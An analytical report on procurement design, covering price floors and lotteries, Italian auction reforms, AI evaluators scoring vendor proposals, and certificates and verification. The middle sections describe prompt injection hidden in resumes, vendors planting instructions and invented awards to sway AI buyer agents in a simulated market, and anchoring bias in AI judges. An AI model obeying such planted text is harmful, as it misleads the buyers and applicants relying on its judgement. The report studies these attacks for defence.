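A government that also counts vendors' profits as a benefit will tolerate more randomness. In another of Zhang's examples, a random draw creates the most value overall but costs the buyer 8.75 more on average than the product is worth to it. If the buyer has to break even, the best design lets vendors with costs up to about 43 compete with bids between about 29 and 43. Most vendors have higher costs and can only bid 100, and that bid counts about 3 percent of the time.

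The buyer doesn't ask vendors about quality under either design, so they have nothing to gain from a false claim. The buyer accepts that it will often get a mediocre product, and the rules only reduce how strongly price competition favours the worst vendors. The buyer also has to know how costs vary across vendors and how quality rises with cost. Zhang leaves out collusion, default, repeat business and vendors' decisions about whether to bid. Collusion and entry may matter a lot in a lottery, because a firm that can enter under several names gets several chances to win.

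### What happened in Turin

Italian public works offer a field test of what happens when a buyer moves to strict price competition. Until mid-2006, national rules required local governments to award most works contracts below about €5 million by an "average bid" rule. Firms bid discounts off the reserve price, and a formula discarded the largest discounts and chose a winner near the middle. Firms therefore tried to predict one another's bids, and a firm with unusually low costs had little advantage. In Turin, the winning discount settled at around 18 percent, and about 60 firms bid for a typical contract. Decarolis (2017), in *Comparing Public Procurement Auctions*, estimated that this rule misses the lowest bidder about two thirds of the time. Firms also rigged the auctions, and about 95 of them were accused in a Turin court case of forming eight cartels.

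In January 2003 the Municipality of Turin responded by switching to first-price auctions, in which the largest credible discount wins. The County of Turin, a separate authority, followed two months later. The central government challenged the change in court, which kept other authorities from copying it until 2006. *Awarding Price, Contract Performance and Bids Screening* (Decarolis, 2013) used those other authorities as a comparison group to estimate the effects of the switch.

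| Effect of first-price awards | Municipality of Turin | County of Turin |
|---|---|---|
| Winning discount (points of the reserve price) | +12 to 14 | +8 to 9 |
| Cost overruns (points of the reserve price) | +4 to 7 | 0 to +2, not significant |
| Delay (percent of contract length) | +19 to 39 | +8 to 13, not significant |
| Days from opening bids to award | +24 to 34 | +35 to 59 |

In the Municipality, cost overruns cancelled out between a third and a half of the savings from lower prices. Firms that won contracts with large discounts asked for more money later, and the authority often agreed. The rules allowed extra payments only in exceptional cases, but a half-finished road gives the contractor a strong bargaining position. Penalties for late completion were small, and officials seldom enforced them.

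Decarolis attributes much of the difference between the two authorities to *bid screening*. Before awarding a contract, engineers can ask a firm to justify an unusually low price and exclude it if they don't believe the answer. In later Italian data, they rejected the largest discount in about 10 percent of first-price auctions. The County spent much longer on screening than before, and its performance hardly worsened, but its prices also fell less, probably in part because firms that expect scrutiny avoid extreme bids. Even using the highest estimate of the extra delay, Decarolis puts the cost of the engineers' time at about €19,000 per contract, while the switch saved roughly €80,000 to €100,000 per contract after overruns.

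The sample has only two authorities, and the County had other reasons to resist overruns, including a smaller budget and less tax revenue of its own. When Decarolis lets each authority follow its own trend over time, the effects on overruns and delays are no longer statistically distinguishable from zero, and the Municipality's gain in discounts falls from 12 points to about 6. Decarolis had no measure of the quality of the finished work.

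Later reforms suggest that screening is a heavier burden. Between 2008 and 2011 Italy forced authorities that had kept the average-bid rule to use first-price auctions for contracts above €1 million. Winning discounts in their auctions rose from about 16 to 36 percent, but the average time to award rose from 30 days to 113, partly because their contracts were now larger. Small authorities complained that they lacked staff to screen bids, and the government brought the old rule back in 2011. AI tools might reduce the work, since much of screening consists of reading cost justifications. But a justification is also a claim by the vendor, so the tools would need some way to check it.

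A floor price has to come from the buyer, as the average-bid rule shows. Several European countries and many Japanese local governments compute a minimum price from the bids. Akai, Saijo and Serizawa, in *An Experimental Study of Procurement Auctions with Endogenous Minimum Prices*, point out that firms can then gain by bidding higher, which raises the minimum and excludes cheaper rivals. Minimum prices can also weaken collusion. Chassang and Ortner (2019), in *Collusion in Auctions with Constrained Bids*, found this effect in Japanese procurement, where cartel members could no longer punish a cheat by bidding far below it. Winning bids can even fall after a buyer introduces a minimum, which is some reassurance for a buyer that suspects a cartel and is considering the lowball lottery.

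### When low bids do not mean low quality

The case for a floor or a gap depends on the assumption that vendors with lower costs supply worse products. Zhang shows that the results still hold when cost does not fully determine quality, with *v(c)* as the average worth of products from vendors with cost *c*. But *v(c)* has to rise fast enough with cost. If each extra dollar of cost adds less than a dollar to *v(c)*, then under standard assumptions about how costs vary, an ordinary second-price auction with a reserve price is best.

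A good vendor may be better organised and therefore have lower costs. Suppose A's cost were 45 instead of 80, with B's still 50. B could still claim a worth of 120, but A would beat it on price, and the buyer would pay 50 for a product worth 120. B would gain nothing by lying. A price floor of 80 would leave the buyer choosing between A and B at random, which would cut its average gain from 70 to 15.

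The earlier example with two vendors and costs between 0 and 100 shows how large the loss from a wrong guess could be. The right-hand column assumes that quality is unrelated to cost and that the average product is still worth 133.3.

| Buyer's average gain | Quality rises with cost | Quality unrelated to cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary second-price auction | 33.3 | 66.7 |
| Lowball lottery with a floor of 75 | 36.8 | 52.6 |
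| Random draw at a price of 100 | 33.3 | 33.3 |

The buyer gains 3.5 from the floor if it is right about the link between cost and quality, and loses 14.1 if it is wrong. If those are the only two possibilities, the floor is worth using only when the buyer is at least 80 percent sure it is right. The ratio of gain to loss depends on this particular curve, and a steeper link would favour the floor more. Still, a buyer with only a hunch that low bids are suspicious should probably keep the auction.

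Evidence on the link is mostly indirect. The Turin results fit it, since stronger price competition seems to have worsened performance. Carril, Gonzalez-Lira and Walker (2026), in *Competition under Incomplete Contracts and the Design of Procurement Policies*, found a similar pattern in US defence contracts. Where a regulation required agencies to advertise contracts, more firms bid and award prices fell, but overruns and delays got worse. They also estimate that contractors differ widely in performance, so competition could select the wrong ones. But neither result proves that the cheapest firms were worse to begin with. A firm that wins at a very low price has less money to do the job and more reason to cut corners, and an inexperienced firm may win because it underestimated its costs. Decarolis says the Turin data cannot separate these explanations.

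Other work points the opposite way. *Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes* (Andreyanov, Decarolis and colleagues, 2023) studies a buyer that began rating its vendors and considering the ratings when awarding contracts. The share of audited safety and quality standards that vendors met rose from 25 to 90 percent, at virtually no cost to the buyer. Good work in that market apparently did not require a much higher price, although vendors may have absorbed some of the expense in the hope of winning later contracts. *Procurement with specialized firms* (Boone and Schottmüller, 2015) analyses a market where some firms are cheaper at low quality and others at high quality, so firms can't be ranked simply from cheap to expensive. A buyer there can't infer much from a low cost without knowing which quality level it is for.

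Both designs also assume that each vendor's product is fixed. If A can win at a floor price of 80 and then ship the basic version that costs 50, the buyer in the coin toss always gets a product worth 70 and loses 10. An ordinary price auction would do better, because both vendors would plan to ship the basic product and bid 50, and the buyer would gain 20. A higher price protects the buyer from choosing a bad vendor, but it gives the winner no reason to deliver good work unless something after the award depends on the quality delivered.

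## How AI evaluators score written claims, and how vendors inflate them

A floor price or a lottery protects the buyer by ignoring what vendors write about quality. Most buyers do read and score those claims, which can be worthwhile if vendors lose something by exaggerating. Because vendors can influence the scores, a score's usefulness depends on what changes it and how much vendors lose by inflating it.

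### From a written bid to a number

When a buyer uses a language model as an evaluator, software extracts the text from the vendor's file and gives the model a prompt containing the task, the proposal and a rubric, which is a written standard for each score. The model writes its answer one piece at a time, choosing each piece according to probabilities that depend on everything in the prompt. The score is one of those pieces, so anything in the prompt can shift it, including text that has no bearing on quality.

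Telling an AI evaluator that an earlier draft got a failing score can lower its grade for the current one. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models repeatedly grade 20 texts of fairly good quality, which produced about 185,000 usable grades. The scale ran from 0 to 5, and a text needed 4 to pass. In one version of the prompt, they added a note that the text was a revision and gave a score for the earlier attempt, picked at random from below 4. Seven of the eight models then gave lower grades. The grades from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped by 0.7 points, and its pass rate fell by 22 percentage points. The pass rate of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 fell by 14 percentage points. Neither asking for step-by-step reasoning nor warning the model to disregard the note reduced the total effect in the case they tested.

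Buyers often ask vendors to revise their proposals. If the first-round score stays in the AI evaluator's prompt, a vendor that has fixed a weakness may not get full credit for the fix. The buyer can avoid this by grading each revision from scratch.

Errors that depend on how a vendor writes are harder to remove than random errors, and Sano and Tsuruoka's reassuring result about random errors does not cover them. Earlier research found that AI judges tend to favour answers that are long or cite authorities, even when the content is no better. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this on six judges in *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*. They rewrote good answers to 50 questions in 11 ways each and had the judges score them from 1 to 10.

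Padding lowered the average score given by OpenAI's GPT-4o from 9.12 to 8.78. An irrelevant or wrong citation lowered it to 3.94, and a factual error to 4.00. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered their scores even more for factual errors, by nearly six points. The exact sizes of these drops deserve some caution, because Gao and colleagues had kept a rewritten answer only once a GPT-4o judge gave it at least 9, and it is odd that GPT-4o later scored some groups of these answers around 4.

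### What a lie has to cost

Until now, vendor B could claim at no cost that its product was worth 120 (figures are in thousands of dollars). The evaluator accepts no claim above 120, so A has no room to exaggerate. Suppose instead that exaggerating costs B *k* for each unit of false value, perhaps in staff time spent inventing convincing detail. B's product is worth 70, so claiming 120 adds 50 of false value and costs B 50*k*. As before, the claim earns B 30 before that cost, so B profits from lying only if 50*k* is less than 30, which means *k* is below 0.6.

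Giving claimed quality less weight can help when claims cost something, though not when they are free, as the last section showed. If the buyer gives quality a weight of *w*, each extra dollar of claimed value lets B ask for *w* dollars more, so exaggeration stops being profitable once *w* is below *k*.

| Cost of exaggeration, *k* | B's profit from lying | Buyer's gain at full weight | Buyer's gain at a weight just below *k* |
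|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −10 | 20 | 30 |
| 0.4 | 10 | −10 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 20 | −10 | 0 |
| 0 | 30 | −10 | −10 |

In the first row, B has no reason to lie and A wins at either weight. In the second and third rows, the lower weight makes B honest, but B still wins, because a weight below 0.6 counts too little of A's extra quality to cover A's extra cost. The buyer gains only because it pays B less. When *k* is 0.4, it pays about 60 for a product worth 70. If the buyer knew the two vendors' costs, it would do better to offer 50 and take B's product openly, as in the last section.

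Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, analysed the problem with many participants. In procurement terms, each vendor has a true quality and a "gaming ability", and the buyer can observe neither. The buyer sees

claim = true quality + *m* × *w* × gaming ability,

where *m* measures how easily vendors can manipulate the claim and *w* is the weight the buyer puts on it. A higher weight therefore causes more exaggeration. The buyer wants its estimate of quality, *w* times the claim plus a constant, to be as close to the truth as possible.

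In the numerical example, true quality and gaming ability vary equally and independently, and *m* is 1. A buyer that studied claims made before anyone had a reason to exaggerate would choose a weight of 1. Once vendors respond, the claims become noisier and the best-fitting weight falls. A buyer that keeps refitting its rule to new data ends up at 0.68, but the best weight for the buyer is 0.59. Lowering the weight slightly from 0.68 barely affects how well the buyer uses the data, because the fit is at its best there, but it reduces exaggeration and makes the claims more informative.

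The formula also gives the size of the gain. If the average squared error is 1 when the buyer ignores claims, it is also 1 at the naive weight, about 0.32 after refitting, and 0.29 at the best weight. Most of the benefit comes from adjusting for exaggeration at all. To get the rest, the buyer has to commit to the best weight, 0.59, even though the data that come in under it would seem to justify 0.74. A buyer that retrains its evaluator on each year's bids would drift away from the best weight without anyone deciding to.

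Claims lose information because vendors differ in how well they can game the evaluation. If every vendor exaggerated by the same amount, the buyer could subtract it. AI writing tools may make exaggeration easier to correct for by giving weak writers the same polish as strong ones. But they also make claims easier to manipulate, and as manipulability *m* grows, the best weight to place on claims falls to zero.

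Many procurement decisions are pass or fail. In *Test Design under Falsification*, Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022) worked out the best test when participants can falsify its inputs at a cost. Suppose vendors' quality is spread evenly from 10 points below the buyer's real requirement to 10 above it, passing is worth 1 to a vendor, and faking a point costs 0.2. If the buyer sets the pass mark at the real requirement, vendors up to five points short will fake the missing points and pass.

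The buyer can instead set the pass mark five points above what it needs. A vendor that meets the requirement exactly breaks even by faking the five points. One that falls a point short would have to fake six, spending 1.2 to gain 1, so it doesn't try. All the qualified vendors pass, some by exaggerating, and no unqualified vendor passes.

If the cost of faking falls to 0.08 a point, a slightly unqualified vendor can reach the top of the scale for about 0.8, so even a pass mark there is too low. The best test then passes some unqualified vendors at random, just often enough that faking isn't worthwhile for them. A vendor one point short of being qualified would pass 12 percent of the time. If faking is cheaper still, the test must also fail some qualified vendors at random. If faking is free, the test gives the buyer no useful information unless it can detect falsification.

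These tests would be awkward to run. A losing bidder would surely object to a rule that passes a worse rival at random, and qualified vendors near the requirement have to exaggerate at their own expense because the buyer expects it. *Score-based mechanisms* (2024) points out that participants avoid this expense under rules that let nobody gain by falsifying. The theory also shows that a test that works perfectly at one cost of faking can become useless as that cost approaches zero.

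### What generative AI does to that cost

The best evidence on what happens when writing takes little effort comes from a market for small coding jobs. On Freelancer.com, an employer posts a job, freelancers each send a price and a short proposal, and the employer picks one. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied about 61,000 such jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024, before and after the release of ChatGPT. They used an AI model to rate how closely each proposal was tailored to the job, on a scale from 0 to 18. In a small check, the model's ratings differed from a human reader's by no more than two human readers' ratings differed from each other.

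Before ChatGPT, a proposal one standard deviation better tailored to the job improved a freelancer's chances as much as cutting the price by $25.67, in a market where the average bid was about $150. Employers had good reason to reward tailoring, because freelancers who spent longer on an application wrote more tailored proposals and were also more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Freelancers spent an average of only about a minute and a half on an application, but that was enough to distinguish those who had read the job description from those who had not.

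In April 2023 the platform introduced a tool that writes proposals. Proposals written with it averaged 11.9 on the tailoring scale, compared with 5.2 for all proposals before ChatGPT. By 2024 the value of a better-tailored proposal had fallen to $14.85, and tailoring no longer predicted whether a freelancer would do the job well. The time a freelancer spent on the application still predicted this, but employers cannot see how long that was.

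The proposals had been informative because they took effort, and good freelancers were more willing to make it. When the software made that effort unnecessary, a careful proposal no longer distinguished good freelancers from others, even if nobody lied.

Galdin and Silbert then estimated a model of the earlier market and simulated it without written proposals. In the simulation, employers hired freelancers in the top fifth by ability 19 percent less often and those in the bottom fifth 14 percent more often. More able freelancers have somewhat higher costs, so competition on price alone favours the weaker ones, much as it favoured vendor B. Employers were about as well off because wages fell by 5 percent, and the total gains from trade fell by only 1 percent. Most of the harm falls on good vendors. The simulation is an extreme case, since proposals in the real market kept some of their value.

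*Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025), another study of the same platform, also found that cover letters became less informative, but it found no evidence that overall matching rates or wages had changed. It suggests that the damage could be worse in markets with fewer credible alternatives to the letter. The two studies may differ on how good those alternatives are, since Galdin and Silbert estimate that a freelancer's visible record, including reputation on the platform, explains only about 3 percent of the differences in ability.

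Vendors also submit more bids when writing them takes less effort. Average applications per job on Freelancer.com rose from 29 to 63, while the number that employers seriously considered rose only from about 12 to 17. The federal jump from 10 responses to 500 is much larger, but it is one official's rough impression, and it covers market research as well as requests for proposals. At two hours each, a reviewer would need half a week for 10 responses and about half a year for 500.

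According to Wilkinson, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement recently acknowledged that AI tools make it easier to produce "highly polished, technically accurate written proposals". It asked vendors for ways to distinguish companies with real ability from those that only use AI to write good proposals.

### Hidden text in resumes

Some people go further and include text that software reads but human readers don't see. There is little data on this in procurement, but there is a large sample from hiring. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 196,682 resumes from the recruiting company hireEZ. They built a detector for such text, then had a model judge whether it was hidden deliberately.

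About 1 percent of the resumes, 2,030 in total, contained hidden text. More than 90 percent of those hid ordinary qualifications, such as lists of skills. The rest, roughly 140 resumes or 7 in every 10,000 overall, hid instructions to the screening software. Hiding qualifications predates language models, since applicants were already doing it in 2019, when screening software mostly matched keywords.

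In the longer of their two datasets, the share of resumes with hidden prompts stayed between 0.6 and 0.8 percent until the end of 2023, rose to about 1.2 percent in 2024 and fell back to 0.67 percent by late 2025. Nordqvist (2026), in *1% of resumes contain hidden prompts to trick AI hiring tools*, reported that the number of such resumes rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025. Since their share was falling, the rise mostly reflects growth in the total number of resumes. Nordqvist also quotes a co-author's warning that some applicants may have used templates without knowing what was in them.

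Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the hidden text worked, partly to avoid harming real applicants. According to the experimental evidence summarised in *ResumeShield* (2026), hidden self-promotion improves a candidate's ranking when the candidates are of similar quality and few of them use it, but the gain collapses once the practice is widespread. Procurement contests often resemble the first case, with a handful of bidders who have all met the minimum standard. So a 1 percent rate should not much reassure a buyer choosing among three close bids.

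Detectors can catch manipulated resumes, but their success depends on what they look for. Two general-purpose detectors designed to spot suspicious instructions found only 5 and 7 percent of the manipulated resumes in a labelled test set. A third found 87 percent but flagged so many honest resumes that fewer than 1 in 100 of its alarms were correct. The researchers' own detector was right in 86 percent of the cases it flagged. It relies on the manipulative text being hidden, so it cannot catch a false qualification printed in plain view.

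### AI buyers in a simulated market

Buyers' agents also choose among sellers without a human reading the offers. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which AI agents shop for restaurant meals and home contractors for customers. Each customer needs certain items and features, and an agent succeeds only if it finds a business that offers all of them. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented.

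Given the three best-matching businesses, agents running GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. But when the search returned 100 results instead of 3, customers' total gains fell by 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4, 44 percent with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning), and 4 percent with GPT-4o. Most agents contacted few businesses no matter how many they saw, so an agency with 500 responses can't assume that an AI model will compare them all carefully.

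Bansal and colleagues then let some businesses cheat in their descriptions by inventing awards or popularity, spreading fears about competitors, or planting instructions aimed at the buyer's software. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* summary also reports how often most of the models took the first offer they received.

| Buyer's model | Took the first offer | Invented awards and popularity | Planted instructions |
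|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | Almost no effect | Almost no effect |
| GPT-4.1 | 60% (contractors) | Little effect | Little effect |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87% | Little effect | Some payments lost to the strongest version |
| GPT-4o | 100% | Some payments moved to the cheat | Nearly all payments moved to the cheat |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80% | Payments moved to the cheat | Nearly all payments moved to the cheat |
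| Qwen3-4B | 100% | Payments moved to the cheat | Nearly all payments moved to the cheat |

GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B are small models that anyone can download, so a buyer might choose them to save money or to keep bids on its own computers. In this market, a buyer that uses them could lose every purchase.

The preference for first offers affected strong models as well as weak ones. Even GPT-4.1, which did best, took the first offer 60 percent of the time and the third 13 percent. In such a market, a vendor gains more by replying quickly than by improving its product. Formal procurement avoids most of this problem because bids stay sealed until a common deadline and the evaluator compares them together. An agent that negotiates small purchases with many suppliers may have no deadline, so its owner would have to impose one.

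### What stronger models resist

The tricks that work on weak models mostly fail on strong ones. None of the manipulations in the simulated market worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the best judges in Gao and colleagues' test marked down padding, irrelevant citations and factual errors. Neil Gong, who co-wrote the resume study, told Nordqvist that hidden instructions would have worked completely a few years ago. A buyer that uses a capable model and checks files for hidden text has probably dealt with the crudest forms of *score inflation*, in which a vendor raises its bid's score without raising the quality it supplies.

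An AI judge that resists tricks can still accept a plausible claim that is false. The factual errors that the judges caught were wrong answers to questions with known answers. If a payroll vendor invented an error rate in a short, modestly worded bid with no hidden text, the model would have no fact to check it against.

Better models also help vendors make a false claim consistent across a 200-page proposal, which once took skilled staff and left mistakes for an evaluator to find. Stronger evaluators may raise *k* by catching more of the remaining inconsistencies, but better writing tools lower it. Evidence from Freelancer.com suggests that writing tools have had the larger effect so far, at least where employers judge short proposals themselves.

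The newest models in these experiments, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from late 2025, and developers have since released stronger ones. Resistance varied so much between models that an evaluator bought in late 2026 could do better or worse than these results suggest. The tasks also differed greatly from real procurement. Gao and colleagues' judges scored answers to questions, and Kapetanovic and colleagues' texts included summaries and creative writing. Buyers and sellers in the simulated market didn't learn from earlier sales, whereas a vendor that bids every month can learn what a particular evaluator rewards. Zhang and colleagues found no resumes with hidden text tuned by computer against a specific model, but a defence contractor has far more at stake than a job applicant and might try it.

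None of these experiments measured *k*, which the buyer's choice of weight depends on. Before trusting an evaluator, a buyer could estimate *k* by taking proposals from past contracts whose delivered quality it knows, paying people to raise the proposals' scores without changing what the vendor would supply, and recording how much each extra point costs. It would have to repeat this whenever it changed the evaluator or vendors got better writing tools.

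## Certificates and other evidence checked before the award

If a payroll vendor invents an error rate, an AI evaluator that reads only the bid has nothing to check it against. Buyers therefore ask for evidence, such as a laboratory report, a security certificate or accounts signed by an outside accountant. This evidence is more informative than a written claim because a vendor with a poor product may be unable to produce it.

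### When silence gives a vendor away

Suppose certificates are free and impossible to forge, and each shows exactly what a product is worth. Three vendors sell products worth 120, 100 and 70 (in thousands of dollars). The buyer knows these values but not which vendor has which, and pays each vendor what it expects that vendor's product to be worth.

If nobody shows a certificate, the buyer expects each product to be worth the average, 96.7. The vendor with the best product then gains 23.3 by showing its certificate. The buyer now knows that the two silent vendors have products worth 100 and 70, so it expects 85 from each, and the middle vendor gains 15 by showing its own. The buyer then knows that the last silent vendor's product is worth 70.

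A buyer can get vendors to disclose their quality without a disclosure rule or a penalty, as long as it assumes the worst about any vendor that stays silent. Economists call this *unravelling*. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, showed that it works with any number of quality levels. An AI evaluator that scores each bid on what it contains may not assume the worst unless its rubric counts a missing certificate against the vendor.

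Costly certificates can stop disclosure partway. If a certificate costs 20, the best vendor gains 3.3 after paying for it. The middle vendor would gain only 15 before paying, so it doesn't buy one, and the buyer pays 85 for each remaining product. If a certificate costs 25, no vendor buys one.

Good vendors sometimes have no certificate to show, perhaps because the testing laboratory has a waiting list. Dye (1985) analysed this problem in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*. Suppose the buyer faces one vendor, equally likely to have any of the three products and with an even chance of holding a certificate. A silent vendor may be hiding a poor product or may have no certificate, and the buyer's best estimate of its product's value is 90. A vendor with the poor product therefore gets 90 for something worth 70, and a vendor with the best product also gets 90 if it has no certificate.

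If the poor vendor can forge a certificate at no cost, the certificate tells the buyer no more than the bid did.

### Which lies evidence rules out

Most evidence rules out some lies but leaves others possible. Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, modelled this by listing the claims each type of vendor could make without being caught.

Suppose payroll records can prove that a firm has at least a certain number of support staff. A firm with 60 can pass as one with 40 by leaving out some records, but a firm with 20 cannot pass as one with 40. The records work well for a buyer who wants a large support team, because vendors can only understate their staff, which none of them wants to do. They don't help a buyer who has reserved a contract for small firms, because a large firm can hide staff.

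Suppose vendors can overstate their staff numbers by one step, perhaps by listing part-timers as full-time staff. A firm with 20 can pass as 40 and a firm with 40 can pass as 60, but a firm with 20 cannot pass as 60. A buyer that needs a firm with at least 40 staff and accepts any claim of 40 will also admit firms with 20. If it accepts only claims of 60, it gets exactly the firms it wants, but those with 40 have to exaggerate to get in. No rule under which every vendor tells the truth could do the same, because firms with 20 would copy the honest claim of 40. Perez-Richet and Skreta's raised pass mark relies on the same effect.

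This is an exception to the *revelation principle*, a standard result that whatever a buyer can achieve with any rules, it can also achieve with rules under which everyone reports truthfully. Green and Laffont proved that the principle still holds in general if, whenever a vendor of type X can pass as type Y and type Y can pass as type Z, type X can also pass as type Z. This condition holds when vendors can withhold records but not alter them. It fails when vendors can exaggerate their records slightly but not greatly, and a buyer who insists on honest reports may then end up with a worse choice of vendors.

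### Whom to check

Checking evidence takes time, so a buyer would rather not check every bidder. In *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014) worked out the best policy when a check always reveals the truth and payments cannot depend on what vendors say. These assumptions fit procurement when the price is fixed and vendors compete only on quality.

The buyer names one vendor as the default. If every rival's claim falls below a threshold, the default vendor wins without any checks. Otherwise, the buyer checks the vendor whose claim is highest after subtracting the cost of the check, and that vendor wins if its claim is true.

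Suppose the buyer's gain from each of two vendors, after paying the fixed price, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and a check costs 8.

| Policy | How often the buyer checks | Buyer's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the same vendor | Never | 50.0 |
| Check the vendor with the highest claim | Always | 58.7 |
| Favour one vendor unless the rival claims 40 or more | 60% of the time | 60.8 |

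The threshold is 40 because the check costs 8, and when the rival's true figure is 40, choosing the better of the two vendors gains the buyer 8 on average over taking the default. A lower claim isn't worth checking.

Neither the default vendor nor a rival gains by lying. A rival that exaggerates can win only after a check, which would expose the exaggeration. The default vendor wins without a check only when no rival reaches the threshold, and in that case its own claim doesn't affect the result. If a rival does reach the threshold, the default vendor needs the highest claim to win, and the buyer then checks that claim too.

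The best default is a vendor that is expensive to check or that the buyer already expects to be good. If two vendors look equally good on average and cost the same to check, the better default is the one whose quality the buyer is less uncertain about, often the incumbent. A public buyer may find this choice hard to defend to the losing firms. The buyer must also keep checking even though every check will confirm the vendor's claim if the policy works, because skipping a few checks to save money would give vendors a reason to lie.

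If AI tools cut the cost of a check from 8 to 2 without making it less accurate, the threshold falls to 20, the buyer checks 80 percent of the time, and its average gain rises to 64.9.

The European Union uses a simpler version of checking only the top bidder. Under its 2014 procurement directive, bidders submit a standard self-declaration, the European Single Procurement Document, stating that they are eligible and have the required finances and experience. Before the award, the authority normally asks only the intended winner for the supporting documents. This spares the losing bidders the paperwork, and a firm gains nothing by lying if the authority finds the lie in the documents. But the declaration covers the firm's fitness to bid, not the quality of its offer. The directive requires authorities to verify claims about quality when they have doubts, so a plausible false claim may go unchecked.

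Real checks also miss some lies. Vendor B earned 30 from its false claim, so if one false certificate in ten gets past the buyer, B still expects to earn 3 by trying, while it would earn nothing by being honest. B will try unless forging the certificate costs more than 3 or the buyer punishes failed attempts. The directive lets authorities exclude a firm for up to three years for serious misrepresentation.

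### Who pays the certifier

Many buyers rely on outside certifiers, but the vendor usually chooses and pays them, so a certifier that reports bad news may lose its client. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where many industrial plants must hire private auditors to measure their pollution.

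The experiment ran for two years and covered 473 plants, about half of which moved to a new system. Under that system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers repeated the measurements at a random sample of the plants. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'.

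Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (airborne dust and soot), while the engineers' measurements showed that 59 percent did. Auditors' readings tended to sit just below the legal limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more truthful only under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives, not from choosing better auditors.

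The plants then cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average. A plant had little reason to buy cleaner equipment while it could get a passing report without it. Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so we can't tell how much random assignment, central payment or repeat measurements would achieve alone. Engineers can also measure pollution again within weeks, while a certifier's opinion of a management plan would be much harder to check.

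A buyer or an online procurement platform could copy the design by charging every bidder the same fee, choosing the laboratory itself and retesting a few samples. AI agents could easily assign laboratories and handle payments, but someone would still have to retest the samples.

### Forged evidence

Sapa Profiles, an Oregon manufacturer of aluminium parts, issued certificates based on its own tensile tests, in which a machine pulls a metal sample until it breaks. The US Justice Department announced in 2019 that staff had falsified results for 19 years and sent the certificates to hundreds of customers. NASA's investigators linked the company's metal to the failures of two Taurus XL rockets, in 2009 and 2011. The nose cone of each rocket failed to separate, and NASA lost two climate research satellites, a combined loss it put at more than $700 million. The company agreed to pay $46 million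 to NASA, the Defense Department and others.

Any customer could have paid a laboratory to retest a sample, but customers have little reason to when a certificate looks routine. If customers rarely retest, a vendor like B is very likely to get a forged certificate accepted, and it keeps nearly all of its 30.

Generative AI affects the other side of B's calculation by making documents easier to forge. In August 2026, the Civilian Board of Contract Appeals, which hears disputes between US agencies and their contractors, ruled on altered financial statements in a case between the Department of Veterans Affairs and Venergy, a construction management company. According to Washington Technology's *Contractor may have used AI to falsify payment dispute financial documents* (2026), the department alleged that someone at Venergy had placed electronic white boxes over schedules of contracts and earnings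 in three years of audited statements. Venergy's chief executive testified that a former employee who favoured Grok, xAI's chatbot, would have had access to the chief executive's Adobe account. The chief executive did not know whether that person had made the changes.

The board concluded that the department would have faced a claim inflated by more than $1.1 million if it had not noticed. It dismissed Venergy's $4.23 million claim as a sanction. The AI's role is unproven, and hiding text behind a white box does not require AI. The dispute also arose long after the award, so it is only indirect evidence about bids.

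The forgery failed because the department's expert could not reconcile the statements with information the department already had. Comparing a bid with existing records is a promising check for AI evaluators, which can go through years of earlier filings far more cheaply than an official can. But it works only where the buyer holds other records, so it is weakest against a new vendor. In the article that Washington Technology carried, Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, told Nextgov/FCW that detecting AI-driven fraud now depends on whistleblowers or on fakes bad enough for a person to spot. She said the government is "fully unprepared for how bad this is going to get".

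### Outside assessors for defence contractors

The US Defense Department has spent six years trying to replace self-attestation with outside checks. Contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified information must meet 110 security requirements, and for years the department mostly relied on contractors' own statements that they complied. In 2019 its inspector general found that contractors did not consistently apply the rules, including basic ones on strong passwords and multifactor authentication.

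The department responded in 2020 with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) describes the certification's three levels. Firms with the least sensitive information assess themselves every year against 15 requirements. Firms with sensitive defence information were to pass an assessment by an accredited private organisation every three years, and government assessors were to check firms with the most critical information. Self-assessment began on 10 November 2025, and the outside assessments were due to start a year later.

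The Department of War suspended the outside assessments on 13 July 2026, before they started, and kept only self-assessments and some government-led checks, according to its *About CMMC*. Officials may not require outside assessments in new contracts, and the department's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Procedures* orders them to remove the requirement from open solicitations and existing contracts. A task force is reviewing the programme. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that by late October it had outlined short- and medium-term steps.

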